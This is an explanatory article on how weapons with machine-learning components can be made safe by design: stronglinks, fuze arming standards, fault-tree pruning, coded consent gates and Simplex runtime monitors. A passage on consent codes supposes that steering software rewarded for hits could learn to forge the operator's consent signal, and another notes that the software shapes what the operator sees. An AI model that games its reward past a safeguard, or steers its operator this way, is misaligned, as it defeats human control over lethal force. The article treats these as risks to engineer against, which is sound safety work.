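# Deterministic interlocks for weapons with machine-learning components

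## What does it mean to make a weapon safe by design?

In engineering, weapon safety means preventing launches and explosions that nobody ordered. Engineers can assess it by testing a weapon many times and counting the failures. Under design-based assurance, they instead make safety depend on a few simple parts whose behaviour follows from well-understood physics, and analyse those parts closely enough that they don't have to wait for a test to reveal a rare failure. The United States has designed its nuclear weapons this way since the 1970s. Armed forces now also have weapons that contain machine-learning software, which nobody can analyse this way. Whether design-based assurance still works for these weapons depends on how well engineers can isolate the software from the parts that arm and fire them.

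### A loitering munition and its parts

A loitering munition is a small uncrewed aircraft that carries a warhead. After its crew launches it, it circles over an area while a camera scans the ground, and when it detects a target it dives and explodes. One such munition might send its camera images to a target recogniser, a neural network trained on many labelled images, which gives each object in view a category (tank, truck, car) and a score between 0 and 1. The recogniser is a learned component, meaning software whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules that someone wrote by hand. Its developers can measure how often it classifies a set of test images correctly, but they cannot work out from its millions of numerical weights every picture that it would classify as a tank.

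Arming makes the warhead able to explode. Firing can mean either launching the munition or detonating the warhead. Anyone making a safety claim has to specify which they mean, because the munition may circle for a long time between launch and detonation.

The safety-critical path is the chain of parts and signals whose failure could by itself cause a particular accident, so different accidents have different paths. For a warhead that explodes while soldiers are loading the launcher, the path runs from the battery through the arming switch and the firing circuit to the detonator, and does not include the camera. If a designer let any recogniser score above 0.95 close the firing circuit, the recogniser would become part of the path, and an odd shadow that scored 0.96 could cause the accident.

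An interlock is a device, or a simple piece of logic, that blocks an action unless a stated condition holds. In the munition, it could be a switch in the arming line that stays open until the acceleration of launch moves a spring-loaded weight. Fuzes for ordinary shells have long contained similar barriers. Such a switch is deterministic, meaning that the same input always gives the same output, by a rule short enough for someone to analyse completely. A neural network will normally give the same score for the same image, but it isn't deterministic in this sense because its rule is too long for anyone to analyse completely.

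### Why testing runs out

Suppose a developer nevertheless wants to show by testing that the recogniser, wired to the firing circuit, would wrongly set off the warhead at most once in a million occasions. Call the true chance of failure per trial $p$. The chance of seeing $n$ trials in a row without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. The largest $p$ that would still produce such a clean run one time in twenty is the solution of

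$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* gives this as the exact upper limit for a small medical trial in which no patient is harmed. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very nearly −3, the limit is close to $3/n$ once $n$ is more than a few dozen. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes how drug-safety specialists use it to bound the risk of a side effect that nobody in a trial showed.

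If a system completes 3,000 trials without a failure, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is at most one in a thousand. Showing a rate of at most one in a million with the same confidence takes about three million trials without a failure, or five years and eight months at one trial a minute, day and night. If one trial fails, the number needed rises to about 4.7 million. Showing a rate of at most one in a billion would take some 5,700 years at the same pace, even with no failures.

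Testers of AI systems already face this problem at much lower levels of reliability. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applied the same arithmetic to collections of prompts that testers use to provoke harmful answers from AI models. The largest collection reviewed had 2,100 prompts, and even a perfect result on it cannot rule out a failure rate of one in 701. A model that fails once in a thousand prompts would pass all 313 prompts in a smaller collection 73% of the time.

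All of this also assumes that the trials resemble real use. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026), which deals with recognition systems for self-driving cars and biometric access, argues that tests of machine learning must include every kind of case and match the proportions in which those cases occur in use. The developer of a munition may have to estimate those proportions before the war has started, and the opponent has good reason to change them with paint, netting and decoys. If the developer retrains the recogniser, the count of trials must also start again, because the earlier trials tested a different function.

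### The Walske criteria

Nuclear weapon designers ran into the same limit with much simpler hardware. In many early American bombs, the nuclear material sat in a separate capsule that the crew inserted in flight. Until then, an accident could set off the chemical explosive but could not cause a nuclear explosion. From the late 1950s, designers built weapons with the nuclear material permanently inside the explosive. These "sealed-pit" weapons were always complete, so their safety depended on keeping electricity away from the detonators.

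At first, engineers relied partly on assumptions to make nuclear weapons safe. Plummer and Greenwood (1998) recount in *The History of Nuclear Weapon Safety Devices* that analysts assumed soldered joints would melt in a fire and break the circuit, and that a short to ground would turn the weapon into a dud. They built elaborate fault trees (diagrams of how component failures combine into an accident) on these beliefs, some of which were badly wrong. A short to ground can instead start further damage, and in a fire, stray aircraft power can fairly easily reach the terminals of a safety switch. Accidents can also resemble a deliberate release. When a B-52 broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, in 1961, two bombs fell out and one's parachute opened, much as it would have in an attack. Donnell (2011) describes in *A Robust Approach to Nuclear Weapon Safety* how components from this period behaved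 unpredictably in tests, and counts in the accompanying slides 25 "ready/safe" switches that operated inadvertently between 1961 and 1981 because of equipment malfunction or human error.

None of the 32 American nuclear weapon accidents between 1950 and 1980 produced a nuclear explosion. Two of them, at Palomares in Spain in 1966 and near Thule in Greenland in January 1968, scattered radioactive material widely. In March 1968 Carl Walske, who chaired the committee that linked the Pentagon with the Atomic Energy Commission, set numerical limits for all new weapons. Wolfgang (2012), in *The Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety Theme*, reprints them. The limits apply until the weapon receives its prearm signal, and they cap the chance of an unintended nuclear explosion at:

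- one in a billion per warhead lifetime in normal environments, meaning the storage, transport and operating conditions in which the weapon is supposed to stay fully reliable;
- one in a million per accident or exposure in abnormal environments, such as fire, lightning or a crash, after which nobody expects the weapon to work but it must still not go off.

A detonation counts as nuclear if its nuclear yield exceeds that of four pounds of TNT.

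The words "per lifetime" and "per accident" matter as much as the numbers. Earlier requirements set a probability of one in a million without specifying the unit. If it meant one in a million per weapon, a stockpile of ten thousand carried a one-in-a-hundred chance of an accidental nuclear explosion, which no politician could have defended. At one in a billion per weapon, the chance for the same stockpile falls to one in 100,000.

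By the rule of three, demonstrating the first criterion would take three billion warhead lifetimes without a detonation. Donnell judges it impossible to "test-in" safety even for the accident criterion, because realistic accident tests destroy expensive hardware, some need facilities that do not exist, and no number of tests would cover all the accidents that might occur.

### Isolation, incompatibility and inoperability

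Engineers at Sandia National Laboratories, which is responsible for the non-nuclear parts of American warheads, answered with a design method built on three principles.

Isolation means keeping the parts needed for detonation away from any energy that could set them off. Those parts sit inside an "exclusion region" behind a barrier against electrical and other energy. Plummer and Greenwood observe that a perfect barrier would make the weapon perfectly safe but also useless. The barrier therefore needs a gate, called the stronglink, which is a rugged switch that blocks energy even under shock, heat and high voltage and lets it through only after receiving one particular signal.

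The signal that opens a stronglink must be one that nature and ordinary machinery do not produce, a requirement called the principle of incompatibility. Wolfgang notes that a designer would not use 440-volt three-phase current, because commercial power supplies provide it. The stronglink instead responds to a unique signal, a long pattern of binary pulses. Solenoids or motors drive the mechanism inside the switch. Because almost any stray current can move a solenoid, a mechanical discriminator sits between these drivers and the gate. It lets the mechanism advance only if two independent drivers move in the right order, often through 24 steps. Most stronglinks lock after one wrong step and allow no second attempt.

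If each of the 24 steps were a fair coin toss, a random sequence would match about once in 17 million tries. But accidental signals aren't random in this way. A damaged circuit may well produce a regular signal, so designers also have to check each pattern against the signals that real sources generate.

Modern nuclear weapons have two stronglinks with different patterns. According to *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of the US Department of Defense's handbook on nuclear weapons, a human must enter the pattern for the first as evidence of intent, and the weapon may not store it. If the weapon stored the pattern, a fault could play it back. The pattern for the second is often stored in the weapon, in a subsystem that releases it when the warhead's motion matches the expected flight. The second stronglink would not be enough on its own, as the Goldsboro accident showed, because a bomb that falls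 by accident moves much like one that a crew drops on purpose.

Any barrier can fail, and the principle of inoperability covers what happens when the stronglinks do. Designers include a weaklink, a part that the weapon needs to detonate and that fails early and permanently. A common choice is the capacitor that stores energy for the detonators, made from materials with a low melting point. In the example on Donnell's slides, the capacitor fails at 300°F (about 150°C) and the stronglink at 1,100°F (about 590°C), so a fuel fire would make the weapon inoperable well before the stronglink failed.

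This works only if both parts heat up together. In the first generation of stronglinks, developed in the 1970s, the capacitor was not always close to the switch, and Plummer and Greenwood concede that a local hot spot could have defeated the stronglink first.

Stronglinks were still mechanical in 1998 because, according to Plummer and Greenwood, mechanical devices are predictable and deterministic. An engineer can draw every state that a set of gears and ratchets can occupy.

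### Three barriers, a power line and a fire

A fourth idea, independence, turns these devices into numbers. Two events are independent if the occurrence of one gives no information about the other, and only then does the chance of both equal the product of their separate chances. Wolfgang works through a notional warhead, which corresponds to no real design, in which a signal must pass an ordinary internal safety switch and then two stronglinks to reach the firing circuit. Each fails, in the sense of opening when it should not, with a probability of at most one in a thousand. In normal storage and handling all three are in place:

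$$10^{-3} \times 10^{-3} \times 10^{-3} = 10^{-9},$$

which is Walske's one in a billion.

Now the truck carrying the warhead crashes and brings down a power line. Wolfgang makes the worst-case assumption that the crash has damaged and bypassed the ordinary switch, so the calculation leaves it out. That leaves the two stronglinks, which engineers built for abnormal conditions. The product of their failure probabilities is $10^{-6}$, which is the accident criterion. The weaklink is still intact and adds no protection.

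Then the fuel catches fire. As the heat rises, the stronglinks may fail too, and the one-in-a-thousand figure no longer holds for either of them. By that point the weaklink has melted, so the weapon cannot detonate even if current from the power line gets through both stronglinks. Wolfgang compares a stronglink to a steel combination lock and the weaklink to an ice cream bar, which would melt first.

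Of the three steps, the fire depends least on statistics. Wolfgang attributes the whole $10^{-6}$ to the weaklink. The figure rests on an ordering of melting temperatures, with several hundred degrees between them, and on the requirement that both parts sit in the same heat. It doesn't come from a series of a million fires. A sceptic can challenge it by finding a fire that heats only one side of the weapon, whereas repeating the same fire a thousand more times would add very little evidence.

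### Why the small claims are within reach of tests

By the rule of three, showing that a switch fails no more than once in a thousand trials takes about 3,000 trials without a failure, so 9,000 would cover three switches. (Each bound then holds with 95% confidence, and all of them together with about 86%.) Multiplying the three bounds gives a one-in-a-billion chance that all three switches fail together. Testing the whole weapon to that level would take three billion trials, which isn't feasible, whereas the multiplication requires only a good argument that the switches fail independently.

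In practice, Sandia does not fully demonstrate even the smaller number. Brewer (2018), in *Modern U.S. Nuclear Weapon System Safety Design Process*, estimates that showing a one-in-a-thousand chance of failure for one safety subsystem would take about 700 tests without failure. Those tests would give only 50% confidence (0.999 multiplied by itself 693 times is one half), and only for one subset of conditions. Brewer says safety is instead "asserted", based on physics, limited testing, quality control and expert judgement. A separate group of assessors, with its own funding and management chain, then tries to disprove the assertion.

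Engineers can therefore feasibly test one barrier but not the product, though the tests mostly confirm that the part behaves as its physics predicts. Relying on physics and confirmatory tests is reasonable for a capacitor or a ratchet, because few properties matter and an engineer can measure each of them.

Independence is the weaker part of the argument. Brewer, in *Nuclear Safety Design Principles & the Concept of Independence* (2014), warns against the temptation to rely on it without a technical basis. One flood can disable two different components in two different ways. The same corrosion can eat through an outer barrier and, months later, the inner one. A faulty written procedure can lead a technician to leave two safeguards in the wrong state. If a common-cause failure like these opens all the barriers once in ten thousand accidents, multiplying the barriers' separate failure probabilities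 no longer gives the probability that they all fail. Brewer recommends safeguards that run on different kinds of energy, act at different times, or sit on opposite sides of a physical barrier. Whether they differ enough remains a matter of judgement, because there is hardly any accident data to check against.

### Where the criteria stop

Walske's limits apply before the prearm signal. Wolfgang explains that in the 1968 letter, this signal was the acceleration of launch. For the period from the prearm signal until the firing set is armed, Brewer lists looser limits of one in a thousand for bombs and one in ten thousand for missile warheads. Arming should happen as close to the target as designers can reliably manage. Both sets of limits cover only warheads that explode too early, not whether a weapon released on purpose lands on the right target.

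In 2011 Donnell listed as open questions whether hitting the right target is part of safety after launch, and whether a weapon should have to confirm its location or destroy itself if it strays. The gap is tolerable for a nuclear warhead, because people choose the target and set the warhead's path before launch. In the loitering munition, the recogniser may choose the target after launch, when the operator has already given the signal of intent and acceleration has already moved the weight in the arming switch. If the recogniser then classifies an ambulance as an armoured truck, the munition dives and its warhead explodes on impact as designed, even though every interlock has worked.

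## How can a weapon be built so that learned software cannot arm or fire it alone?

Fuze designers have long kept complicated electronics separate from the arming mechanism, and they can treat a learned component in much the same way. Interlocks in the fuze can stop a learned target recogniser from setting off the warhead in the launcher, above the weapon's own crew, or at any other time when nobody has ordered an attack. They would not detect that the recogniser had mistaken an ambulance for an armoured truck.

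### Two environments before arming

A fuze sets off the warhead at the target. Its safety-and-arming device keeps the warhead safe during storage, transport and launch. In older designs, a metal barrier separates a small, sensitive detonator from the main explosive, and arming means moving the barrier aside. Many electronic designs have no barrier and no sensitive explosive, and arming means charging a capacitor to the high voltage that the detonator needs.

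American fuzes must meet MIL-STD-1316, a military standard that dates from the 1960s. The US Military's *MIL-STD-1316 Revision F Notice 1* (2023) revalidated the current revision, F, which came out in 2017. The standard's central rule requires at least two independent safety features that prevent arming, each released by a different physical environment. At least one of the features must respond to something that happens after the munition starts to move.

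*Safety and Arming Device Design Principles* (Fowler, 1999) describes a Navy missile fuze in which two locks hold a rotor that carries part of the explosive. At launch, a solenoid withdraws one lock. A probe then swings out into the airstream, and the pressure of the oncoming air drives a piston that compresses a spring and withdraws the other lock. The spring turns the rotor until the explosive parts line up. Because the energy for arming comes from the flight, a fuze in a warehouse lacks both the signal to arm and the power to do it.

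The standard's limits also lead designers to eliminate single-point failures, in which one broken part arms the fuze. Fowler's example is a barrier that a spring pulls towards the armed position while a single solenoid pin holds it back. A less obvious case is a fuze that recognises the launch order as 15 volts on one wire and the first manoeuvre as 10 volts on another. If a stray 28-volt supply touches both wires, the fuze reacts as though both events had happened.

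Redington (2024), in *Proving Fuze Safety*, lists the highest acceptable probabilities of unintended arming:

- before launch, one in 1,000,000;
- before the munition leaves the launch tube, one in 10,000;
- before safe separation, one in 1,000.

Safe separation is the distance at which the launch crew would be acceptably safe from the munition's fragments. The probability that the warhead explodes must be no more than one in a million until the munition leaves the tube, and "as low as practical" from then until it reaches safe separation.

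The allowed probability of accidental arming rises roughly as the locks are released. If two independent locks each fail one time in a thousand, the chance that both fail before launch is one in a million. After acceleration releases one lock, only the other prevents arming, and the chance that it fails is one in a thousand.

Fowler reports that the Navy had put more than 175,000 fuzes of one acceleration-armed family into service without a safety failure. If each fuze counts as one trial, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about one in 58,000 on the failure rate. That record is too short to demonstrate a rate of one in a million, so the rest of the confidence has to come from the design.

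### Keeping the guidance computer out of the fuze

Fowler advises against using a guided weapon's computer to control when the fuze arms, although this would be convenient because the computer already measures acceleration, speed and position. If the computer generates both arming signals, the fuze can't distinguish a real launch from a computer that has gone out of control. The computer would then have to meet the one-in-a-million limit, which Fowler considers too expensive in most cases.

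The Army's Fuze Safety Review Board, a panel of specialists that must certify a fuze before the Army fields it, takes a similar position. Its chairman, Janow, writes in *An Overview Of The U.S. Army Fuze Safety Review Board (AFSRB)* that raw sensor data may pass through the guidance computer if the computer does not modify it. A computer that processes the data becomes safety-critical. Janow also distinguishes environments from events inside the munition, such as a "good guidance" signal. The board prefers not to accept such events as a reason to arm. A recogniser's signal that it has detected a tank would be an event of this kind.

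In *Take the Fuze Safety Design Quiz, Part I*, Lalbahadur (2018) tests fuze engineers on a design in which the guidance processor confirms that the munition has accelerated at 10 g for eight seconds. Lalbahadur calls this an invalid arming environment, partly because the fuze does not sense the acceleration directly.

Revision F made the separation more explicit. It called for designers to isolate safety features from the munition's other processes and to use the arming logic only for arming, according to Janow's *New Design Safety Requirements of MIL-STD-1316F* (2012). Any software they cannot isolate counts as part of the fuze and must meet the whole standard.

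A neural network inside the fuze would probably fail the rules for chips that control safety features. Hughes (2011), in *Evolving Requirements for the Use of Logic Devices*, explains that designers must use the least complex device that can practically do the job, nobody may be able to reprogram it, and the safety analysis must cover every function it contains. The Department of Defense's *Technical Manual for the Use of Logic Devices in Safety Features* (2012) kept these requirements. A network with frozen weights could satisfy the ban on reprogramming, but it would be hard to justify as the least complex way to detect a launch, and its developers could not list everything it might do.

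Fowler notes that MIL-STD-1316 normally does not apply to the function that detects the target. A learned recogniser outside the fuze can therefore replace an older target sensor without any change to the arming locks. Keeping the network on a separate computer also helps when developers retrain it. The Army board reviews any modification that affects the fuze's safety system, and new weights on that computer should not affect it.

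### Assuming that the software fails

Fuze reviewers check a design with a fault tree, which shows how failures combine to cause a hazard. If two independent failures have probabilities $A$ and $B$ and both are needed to cause the hazard, the tree joins them with AND, and the probability of the hazard is $AB$. If either is enough, the tree joins them with OR, and the probability is $A + B - AB$.

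Many analysts add the probabilities at an OR gate, which is accurate enough when they are small. Redington points out that this approximation does not work for software, because the Army board's guidance treats software and microprocessor logic as adding failure terms "on the order of 100%". Assuming certain failure spares the reviewers from defending a smaller number, but it does not mean that the program fails every time it runs.

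Consider a loitering munition whose warhead explodes in the launcher. For that to happen, a firing signal must reach the detonator AND the fuze must be armed. The firing signal could come from the software OR from a stray current. The fuze arms only if the acceleration lock fails AND the airflow lock fails. Let the software send a false firing signal with probability 1 and the stray current occur with probability $E$. The firing-signal branch then has the probability

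$$1 + E - (1 \times E) = 1,$$

whatever $E$ is. With locks that each fail once in a thousand times, the probability of the accident is

$$1 \times 10^{-3} \times 10^{-3} = 10^{-6}.$$

The result still meets the limit, so the analyst can delete everything below the firing-signal branch. Redington calls this pruning the fault tree and names the software-controlled trigger as a perfect example. Pruning is allowed only if an AND gate joins the software to something with a low probability of failure and the final result meets the safety criteria.

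This calculation does not depend on how the software works. If the designer replaces a hand-written trigger with a neural network, the branch still has a probability of 1 and the accident a probability of one in a million. If tests showed that the network sends a false signal only one time in ten, using that figure would lower the accident probability to one in ten million, but reviewers would then have to trust the tests. Pruning gives up this tenfold reduction so that reviewers do not need the test evidence.

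The locks' failure probabilities must hold even when the software does the worst it can. If the network could also release the airflow lock, that lock's failure probability would have to be set to 1 as well. With only the acceleration lock left, the overall failure probability would be one in a thousand, a thousand times the limit. So before pruning, an analyst has to trace every wire and shared sensor through which the network might affect a lock.

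Pruning also stops working when the locks open as intended. During an attack, acceleration and airflow have released both locks, and the product of the remaining terms is close to 1. The locks then no longer protect against a false firing signal, even though the same tree shows that the munition is safe in its launcher.

### Why code review favours less authority

Fuze rules cover only part of a weapon. For hazards in the rest, American programmes use *MIL-STD-882E*, the Department of Defense's general standard for system safety, issued in 2012. LDRA, a company that sells software testing tools, quotes the standard's premise that the reliability of software "cannot be estimated in the same manner as hardware". The standard instead bases the amount of checking on how much control the software has and how bad an accident could be.

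Analysts first assign each software function to one of five control categories. They combine the category with one of four levels of severity to get a criticality index, where 1 is the most critical. The index determines the level of rigor, meaning the analysis and testing that the developer has to do. For an accident that could kill someone, which falls into the most severe level, the scheme gives:

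| Control category | What the software does | Criticality index | Required analysis, besides testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, autonomous | Controls the hazard with no chance for anyone or anything to intervene | 1 | Requirements, architecture, design and code |
| 2, semi-autonomous | Controls the hazard, but leaves time for an independent safeguard to intervene | 1 | Requirements, architecture, design and code |
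| 3, redundant fault-tolerant | Issues a command that something else must complete, with several independent safeguards | 2 | Requirements, architecture and design |
| 4, influential | Supplies information to an operator | 3 | Requirements and architecture |
| 5, no safety impact | Has no role in the hazard | 5 | None |

A recogniser wired directly to the firing circuit would be in category 1, so its developer would have to analyse the code. Reviewers can check what each instruction does in ordinary software, but the code that runs a neural network may be only a few hundred lines of arithmetic, and the network's behaviour comes from its trained weights.

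In *Interdependence Analysis for Artificial Intelligence System Safety*, Nagy and Miller (2021) conclude that code review is impractical for machine learning. They recommend involving a human in the function, which lowers its criticality enough that the standard no longer requires the review. In their example, a delivery robot identifies its customer by computer vision and a user confirms the match on a screen. But in the accompanying slides, *Using Interdependence Analysis for Artificial Intelligence (AI) System Safety*, Miller and Nagy concede that such a check may not be feasible in other systems, whose owners may have to accept the risk.

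Interlocks can also lower a function's category. If the recogniser can only request an attack and independent hardware must complete the command, there is a good case for putting the function in category 3. One added safeguard may not be enough, because the table gives categories 1 and 2 the same index when someone could die.

Dropping to category 3 removes the code review but leaves the design analysis. Nagy, Sivapragasam and Edwards (2021), in *Functional Hazard Analysis (FHA) and Subsystem Hazard Analysis (SSHA)*, list as an open question what architecture, design or code analysis would mean for a network that its developer only partly understands. The lower category doesn't make the recogniser more accurate, and it is justified only to the extent that the other safeguards can stop a wrong command.

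### Six gates in a loitering munition

A designer could turn these rules into six gates for the loitering munition. This example assumes that its learned software both recognises targets and steers, and that the gates run on separate hardware.

| Gate | What it senses | What it blocks | Can the learned software influence its input? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch consent | A command from the crew | Launch, and power to the fuze | No, if it has no connection to the launcher |
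| Acceleration | The movement of a weight inside the fuze | Release of the first arming lock | Yes, by turning hard, unless the gate ignores later acceleration |
| Safe distance | Airflow and time since launch | Release of the second arming lock | Yes, if it steers the departure |
| Area and time limits | Position and time, against limits set before launch | Final arming | Yes, by flying into the area |
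| Attack consent | A coded message from the operator | Final arming | Not the code, but it can influence the operator |
| Warhead fire | Impact, or closeness to an object | Detonation | Yes, by diving at something |

Launch consent is the easiest to protect. Hughes recommends that power reach the safety logic as late in the launch sequence as practical, because an unpowered electronic fuze is safe. Until the crew gives the command, no output from the learned software can arm the weapon.

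The acceleration gate needs more care because a munition also accelerates when it turns sharply. Fowler recommends accepting an arming stimulus only within a short window and in a fixed order. Here the gate could accept acceleration only along the launch axis and only in the first second after launch consent. This won't work for some small munitions, which leave their launcher too gently. Fowler notes that acceleration is useless for arming if it never exceeds 1 g, so the designer then has to find another environment to sense.

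The safe-distance gate opens once airflow and a timer indicate that the munition has been flying for long enough. For a shell or a missile, this implies that it is far away, but a loitering munition might have circled back over its crew. Janow defines safe separation as the distance at which the crew has a one-in-10,000 chance of being hit by a fragment with an even chance of breaking exposed skin. A simple autopilot could make flight time a fair measure of that distance by flying a fixed outbound leg and handing over to the learned software only after the gate has opened.

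The arming limits in MIL-STD-1316 end at safe separation. They do not cover the return flight, and a loitering munition may spend half an hour above friendly troops after safe separation. Ammunition that bursts in the air over obstacles also often passes over friendly forces, so its designers use command arming. The launch environments release the locks, but the fuze does not arm until it receives a further command near the burst point. In the loitering munition, the area, time and attack-consent gates could delay final arming in the same way.

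The area and time gate compares the munition's position and the time with limits that the crew loaded before launch. The learned software can affect the result by steering the munition into the permitted area, which is acceptable because steering is part of its job. It must not be able to change the limits or supply the position. If the munition found its position by matching camera images with a neural network, an error in that network could open the gate in the wrong place. A separate satellite receiver avoids relying on the network, although an opponent can jam it.

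The attack-consent gate opens only when it receives the operator's coded message. The learned software cannot forge this message because it doesn't have the code, but it does choose the image and label that the operator sees. The gate can therefore confirm that someone agreed to an attack, but not that they had good reason to.

Reviewers have already had to compromise on command arming. Janow describes designs in which a small explosive piston pushes the barrier into the armed position by breaking a tab. The Army board prefers fuzes that arm with energy from the flight, and it regards the tab as a weaker safeguard than a lock. It accepted the designs after rigorous tests of the tab, including rough-handling tests without the separate lock that launch acceleration releases. The board also reasoned that this lock would hold the barrier in the safe position even if the piston fired early, so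 an accident would still require two failures.

The warhead-fire gate adds little protection against the learned software. An impact switch stops the warhead from exploding in mid-air, but software that steers the munition into a building will close the switch. The analyst therefore prunes this branch of the fault tree, and the other five gates have to provide the protection.

### Keeping the code away from the software

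The attack-consent gate depends on a condition from nuclear weapons, where a switch called a stronglink opens only when it receives one unique signal. Spray and Cooper (1992) explain in *The Unique Signal Concept for Detonation Safety in Nuclear Weapons* that engineers don't have to prove that the equipment carrying this signal behaves safely in an accident, provided that the equipment contains no information about the signal. It may not store the pattern in advance or collect several steps and pass them on together. The stronglink has to contain the pattern, typically as steel teeth that no computer can read.

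Accidental signals are biased rather than random, and Spray and Cooper list computer programs among the causes. This applies even more to a trained network, because training deliberately pushes its outputs towards whatever scored well. If developers trained the steering software in a simulator where it could write to the consent line, and rewarded it for hits, it might learn to send the consent message. Making the message a long code would not prevent this if the software could copy it.

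McGovney and Jensen, in *Secure Embedded System Design Methodologies for Military Cryptographic Systems*, show how to meet the condition in electronics. Like the Army's fuze reviewers, they set the probability of software failure to 1. Two processors each store a scrambled version of the output that operates the protected device. To unscramble it, each needs a password that is not stored in the system. Each processor combines the password with its own phrase, runs the result through a hash function (which turns any text into a string of random-looking bits), and uses those bits to recover the output. A simple circuit called a comparator then checks that the two outputs match bit for bit. If they differ, the comparator locks until someone resets the system.

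Without the right password, the processors produce two unrelated strings. Two 16-bit strings match by chance once in 65,536 attempts, and two 32-bit strings about once in 4.3 billion. The comparator allows only one attempt, and even a chance match would usually be the wrong output.

These odds apply only if the learned software cannot write to the comparator directly. Two copies of the same network, given the same image, would normally produce identical outputs. If they ran on the two processors and could write to the comparator, the comparator would detect no mismatch and would block nothing. The network must therefore run on separate hardware, with no connection to the comparator's inputs.

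The condition is also harder to maintain after the operator consents, because the password is then inside the munition. If the operator calls off the attack and the password stays in memory, a later fault could make the munition use it again. *Command Interleaving for Environment Induced Fault Mitigation in High Consequence Embedded Software* (Williams, 2026) deals with operations that a device must never perform early, repeatedly or without authorization, and arming a warhead is clearly one of them. A designer could make each password valid for only one attack and only a few seconds, and have the gate hardware erase it when the time runs out. To attack after that, the operator would have to send a new one.

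## When can a simple monitor guard a complex controller?

Each gate in the fuze blocks one action. Steering is harder to guard because an aircraft needs steering commands many times a second, and cutting them off would cause a crash. If learned software flies a loitering munition, a simpler controller has to be ready to take over when the software makes a mistake. In this arrangement, called runtime assurance, a monitor checks the complex controller during operation and overrides it when the aircraft is about to break a limit.

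### The Simplex architecture

The best-known version is the Simplex architecture. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), engineers first proposed it as a way to try out new and complicated controllers on safety-critical systems. In a loitering munition, it would repeat the following cycle many times a second:

1. The primary controller, which nobody has to trust, computes a command such as a hard left turn.
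2. The monitor reads the munition's position and speed and predicts whether the command would bring it too close to a limit.
3. If it would not, a switch passes the command to the control surfaces. If it would, the switch selects the backup controller instead.
4. The backup flies a simple manoeuvre that its designer has analysed in advance, such as a level circle.

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes the monitor's purpose as limiting the learned controller's authority, not making that controller verifiable. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) point out in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* that verifying the monitor and backup does not get harder as the primary controller grows more complex, and that developers don't have to repeat that verification when they change the primary controller. Fuze reviewers get the same practical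 benefits when they assume that software will fail and prune it from the fault tree.

ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269-21, 2021) standardises this architecture for uncrewed aircraft. It requires the designer to set two limits. The aircraft must never cross the outer limit, and if it does, the safety system has failed. At the inner limit, the monitor switches to the backup. The gap between the limits has to leave enough time for the sensors to send data, the monitor to evaluate it, the switch to operate and the backup to complete its manoeuvre.

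The designer must also work out where the protection applies. If $D_M$ is the set of conditions in which the monitor can detect trouble and $D_R$ the set in which the backup can recover from it, the protected set is their overlap:

$$D = D_M \cap D_R.$$

Suppose a monitor can detect a dangerous bank angle at any height, but the backup needs 200 metres to recover. Below 200 metres, the monitor can still detect the problem, but the aircraft has no protection. ASTM allows designers to use the system only where the monitor can detect the danger and the backup can recover from it.

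### Staying where the backup still works

A monitor that acts only when the aircraft reaches a limit will usually act too late. Hobbs and colleagues illustrate this with a car two feet from a wall and travelling at 100 miles per hour. The car still satisfies the rule "do not touch the wall", but no driver could stop it in time.

Let $d$ be the distance to the wall, $v$ the car's speed and $a$ its strongest braking. The car needs a distance of $v^2/2a$ to stop, so it is safe only if

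$$v^2 \le 2ad.$$

A car at 100 miles per hour that brakes at 8 metres per second squared needs about 125 metres to stop. If the monitor and brakes take half a second to respond, the car needs another 22 metres.

States that satisfy this inequality form a safe set, which is smaller than the set of states that merely obey the rule. The monitor passes on a command only if the car would still be in the safe set afterwards. Otherwise the backup brakes, which by definition keeps the car in the set. The car therefore stays in the safe set at every step, whichever command the primary controller chooses. The argument makes no assumption about how that controller works, so it holds for a neural network, a human driver or a random number generator.

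For an aircraft, engineers can rarely write the safe set as one short inequality. The monitor can instead simulate the backup's manoeuvre from the current state. Let $A$ be the set of allowed states, $\phi(t;x)$ the state that the backup reaches $t$ seconds after starting from $x$, and $B$ a smaller set in which the backup can stay indefinitely. The safe set is then

$$S = \{x : \phi(t;x) \in A \text{ for } 0 \le t \le T, \text{ and } \phi(T;x) \in B\}.$$

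The backup must be able to reach $B$ within $T$ seconds without breaking a limit on the way. For a ground vehicle, $B$ can be any safe parking place. A fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop in the air, so designers often use a loiter circle for $B$.

Suppose that a loitering munition flies at 30 metres per second straight towards the edge of its permitted area, and that its backup is a circle at a bank angle of 30 degrees. The radius of the circle is

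$$r = \frac{v^2}{g \tan 30^\circ} \approx 160 \text{ metres}.$$

If the monitor and controls need one second to respond, the backup has to take over at least 190 metres before the edge.

This assumes still air. In a wind of 10 metres per second, a munition that holds a constant bank drifts downwind by 600 metres a minute and soon leaves the area. The backup therefore has to correct for the wind, which requires a reliable position. Hobbs and colleagues note more generally that a safety guarantee becomes invalid when the real system deviates significantly from its model. One remedy is to calculate every state that a gust or a modelling error could produce and require all of them to be safe. This shrinks the safe set, so the monitor interrupts more often.

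### Ground collision avoidance on the F-16

The strongest operational evidence comes from the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which guards against failures by human pilots and entered service on American F-16 fighters in late 2014. ASTM uses ground collision avoidance as its first worked example and classifies the pilot as the untrusted controller, because even a licensed pilot can become disoriented or pass out.

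Auto GCAS continually predicts the path the aircraft would take if it began to recover now, and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. If the path is about to touch the ground plus a margin, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g. In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a turn at nearly 9 g. The aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Hobbs and colleagues recount that the instructor was shouting a third order to recover when Auto GCAS pulled the aircraft out, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

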